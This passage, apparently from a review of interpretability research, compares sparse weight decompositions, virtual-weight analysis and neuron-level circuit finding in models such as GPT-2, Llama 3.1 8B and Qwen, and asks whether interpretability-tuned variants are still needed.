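Transcoders learn a new function to imitate each MLP. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* instead describes a way to rewrite the original model's weight matrices. The method approximates a matrix W as the product of two mostly zero matrices, A and B, with a set of new units between them. Each unit reads from the inputs with nonzero weights in its column of A and writes to the outputs with nonzero weights in its row of B.

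The method chooses A and B to reproduce the matrix's effect on real activity:

minimise the average of ‖hW − hAB‖² subject to nonzero(A) + nonzero(B) ≤ K

Here h is the matrix's input on a sample of text, and K is the total number of nonzero weights allowed in A and B combined. An MLP output matrix in GPT-2 small has about 2.36 million weights, so at 50% sparsity K is about 1.18 million.

The sample matters because A and B can't reproduce W equally well in every direction. A version fitted to the weights alone, without text, came closer to W at 75% sparsity, with a relative error of 0.366 instead of 0.415, but its predictions were worse. The version fitted to text is more accurate in the directions that matter for typical inputs, so the match may be worse on unfamiliar ones, as with Friedman and colleagues' simplified models.

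The researchers first replaced a single MLP matrix in GPT-2 small, in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, and in Qwen3.5-27B. They compared the methods' circuits only when the replacements' prediction losses were within 0.001 of each other. In GPT-2, the new method reached a low error after a few thousand tokens of text, while trained alternatives such as transcoders needed about a million. Its circuits also used fewer connections to reach the same performance on tasks such as IOI and "greater than", and this advantage held in Qwen3.5-27B. The result shows that the method works on large matrices, but because only one matrix was replaced, it does not establish whether the method can make a whole 27-billion-parameter model readable.

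The sparsity that makes the circuits smaller also makes the rewriting inexact. The researchers tried two exact rewritings of GPT-2's matrix, one using singular value decomposition and the other a random rotation. These had no fidelity gap, but almost every unit connected to almost every input and output, and their circuits needed more connections than the sparse ones.

### When a rewriting becomes a variant

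The gap grows when errors from many matrices add up. The researchers replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, keeping 26.77 million nonzero weights, and the loss was 3.90. They then fine-tuned only the nonzero weights, leaving the rest at zero, and the loss fell to 3.44. A weight-sparse model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights had a loss of 3.45, but it was trained on 2.9 billion tokens, compared with about 21 million for the rewritten model.

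That is a large saving, but the fine-tuned model is an interpretability-tuned variant. It was trained to predict text, not to preserve the original's internal activity, so its computation may have drifted from GPT-2's. It is probably still closer to GPT-2 than a sparse model trained from scratch, because it started from an approximation of GPT-2's matrices, but the circuit scores can't confirm this.

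The scores compare each circuit with the replacement it came from:

sufficiency = task score with only the circuit active / task score of the whole replacement

Suppose the logit difference in favor of the right answer is 4 in the original model, 3 in the replacement, and 2.7 in the circuit alone. The circuit's sufficiency is 90% relative to the replacement, but it accounts for only 67.5% of the original's logit difference.

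This matters less when researchers replace one matrix, because the rest of the model is the original. They could also remove the gap by adding back the leftover matrix, W − AB, as an error term, which restores the original's output exactly on every input. Ablating a unit would then subtract its contribution from the original's own computation. If much of the original's behavior depended on the leftover matrix, the sparse circuit would be incomplete.

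One experiment did use the original GPT-2. For the prompt "The opposite of up is", the researchers used the directions that one unit reads to edit the original's matrix. The edit increased the model's preference for "down" over "left" by 0.216 logits and barely changed its predictions on seven unrelated prompts. Edits based on random units had larger side effects for a similar gain. So the directions this unit reads capture a useful pattern in the original's activity. But the researchers chose what the edit would write, so the experiment doesn't show what the original normally does with that pattern.

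### Writing out every connection

A more ambitious goal is to read a model's circuits from its weights, without choosing a prompt or a task. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) tried this on a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They replaced its MLP with transcoder features, plus an error term, and calculated the direct effect of every token, position and feature on every feature and output it can influence. The model has no LayerNorm, so each effect has a fixed weight, called a virtual weight.

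The rewriting reproduces the original's outputs, but it has about 331 million weights, more than 100 times as many as the original. The original is compact because all these connections pass through a residual stream with only 256 dimensions. Sharing so few dimensions also creates connections that serve no purpose. For example, the largest direct weight from the token "IN" is to the output "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse.

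To find the weights that matter, the researchers estimated each one's effectiveness, or how much it changes the model's predictions on real text:

effectiveness = ½ × average of Varₚ(a)

Here a lists how much the weight changes each token's logit, and Varₚ is the variance of those changes, weighted by the tokens' probabilities p. If a weight adds 2 to the logit of a token with 30% probability, it scores 0.42 on that text. If the token's probability is 0.01%, the same weight scores only about 0.0002, because other parts of the model have already made the token very unlikely. The "utions" weight was about 1,000 times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", which led to plausible capital-letter continuations such as "T" and "E".

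Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the cross-entropy loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But the remaining 30% of the 331 million weights is still about 99 million, or 34 times the size of the original. When the researchers cut the rewriting down to roughly the original's size, its performance fell sharply. Nearly half the weights in a random sample improved the model's predictions on average, so ranking them better probably wouldn't leave a much smaller set.

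Explaining a feature by its largest weights can also be misleading. One feature was active almost only on line breaks in computer code, yet its largest positive weights came from positions in the text. The feature also received information about position through attention, and the two inputs nearly cancelled out, so someone who looked only at the largest weights might wrongly conclude that position determines when it activates. Negative weights distinguished line breaks from other blank space by suppressing the feature on the other tokens.

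Turner and colleagues conclude that identifying useless connections is necessary but not enough for reading circuits from weights, and that researchers also need better units. Their results also imply that a faithful rewriting can reproduce the original's computation and still mislead someone who reads it without checking which connections matter on real text. Testing is also harder in the original model, because no edit to its parameters removes just one virtual weight.

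### Reading the original's own neurons

If neurons are readable enough, researchers don't need new units for the MLPs. Arora and colleagues tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". Mean-ablating all but about 200 of the model's more than 450,000 neurons left this preference almost unchanged, while ablating only those 200 removed nearly all of it.

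Neurons looked much worse than SAE features in earlier comparisons, partly because researchers measured an MLP's output after its final matrix had mixed the neurons together. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activity before this mixing, circuits were about 100 times smaller. They closed the rest of the gap with SAEs by using a better method for choosing neurons, called RelP. It scores a neuron by how much its activity differs between two contrasting sentences, multiplied by an estimate of how strongly that activity affects the answer.

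To make this estimate, RelP treats the model's attention patterns and normalization scales as fixed, as the local replacement models do. But Arora and colleagues used the simplified model only to choose neurons and tested the resulting circuits in the original, so a bad choice would have produced a poor score. The simplification could still miss neurons that work through the normalization scale, such as GPT-2's confidence neurons, and a test based on the preference between two verbs might not reveal the omission.

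Arora and colleagues also repeated a case study that other researchers had done with cross-layer transcoders, in which the model names the capital of the state that contains a given city. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they found small groups of neurons for intermediate steps, such as getting from the city to its state, and could change the answer by steering those neurons. For this task, at least, they didn't need to train a substitute to find the steps.

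Small circuits aren't necessarily easy to explain. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoder features were considerably more interpretable than neurons, even after they set weak neuron activity to zero. More recent results are more favourable to neurons. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Using a description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing an ablated neuron's activity with values predicted from its description reversed 73% of the repairable damage.

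Some behaviours still involve many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but that those neurons generally represent related concepts. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes a concept easier to follow through the model.

### Do researchers still need variants?

These results weaken one of the main reasons for building interpretability-tuned variants: a dense model's neurons seemed too tangled to study. Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers should study the network itself instead of training a second model to untangle it. He also suggests that newer models have become more readable without anyone intending it. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the image model InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after he retrained the model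 with later architectural improvements, which engineers had developed to help deep networks learn. If language models have benefited in the same way, deployed models may already have some of the readability that researchers hoped to get from variants.

Scale is the main objection. Tigges and colleagues found that ablating the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts, or subnetworks, that Qwen uses for each token raised the loss by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai applied the same limit on loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that had to stay active fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number still rose. A circuit for one task may need only a few hundred neurons, as with verb agreement, but a full account of what a large model does on each token would involve far more.

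Neuron-level analysis also leaves out attention. The verb circuit contains only MLP neurons, and Arora and colleagues left the attention heads intact when they ablated the other neurons. A sparse-attention variant might still suggest which tokens a head needs to attend to, and a LayerNorm-free variant makes each component's direct effect easier to measure. Researchers would have to check both kinds of finding in the original model.

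Comparing neurons could help with that check when the variant started from the original's weights, because each neuron then has an obvious counterpart. Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of their base models, which helped an auditor find behaviours that the training had hidden. The same comparison between a LayerNorm-free GPT-2, its original and a plain fine-tuned control could show which neurons changed because of the legibility training. It would have to cover the neurons' causal effects as well as their weights, since the confidence neurons looked the same in the variant even after they had stopped working.
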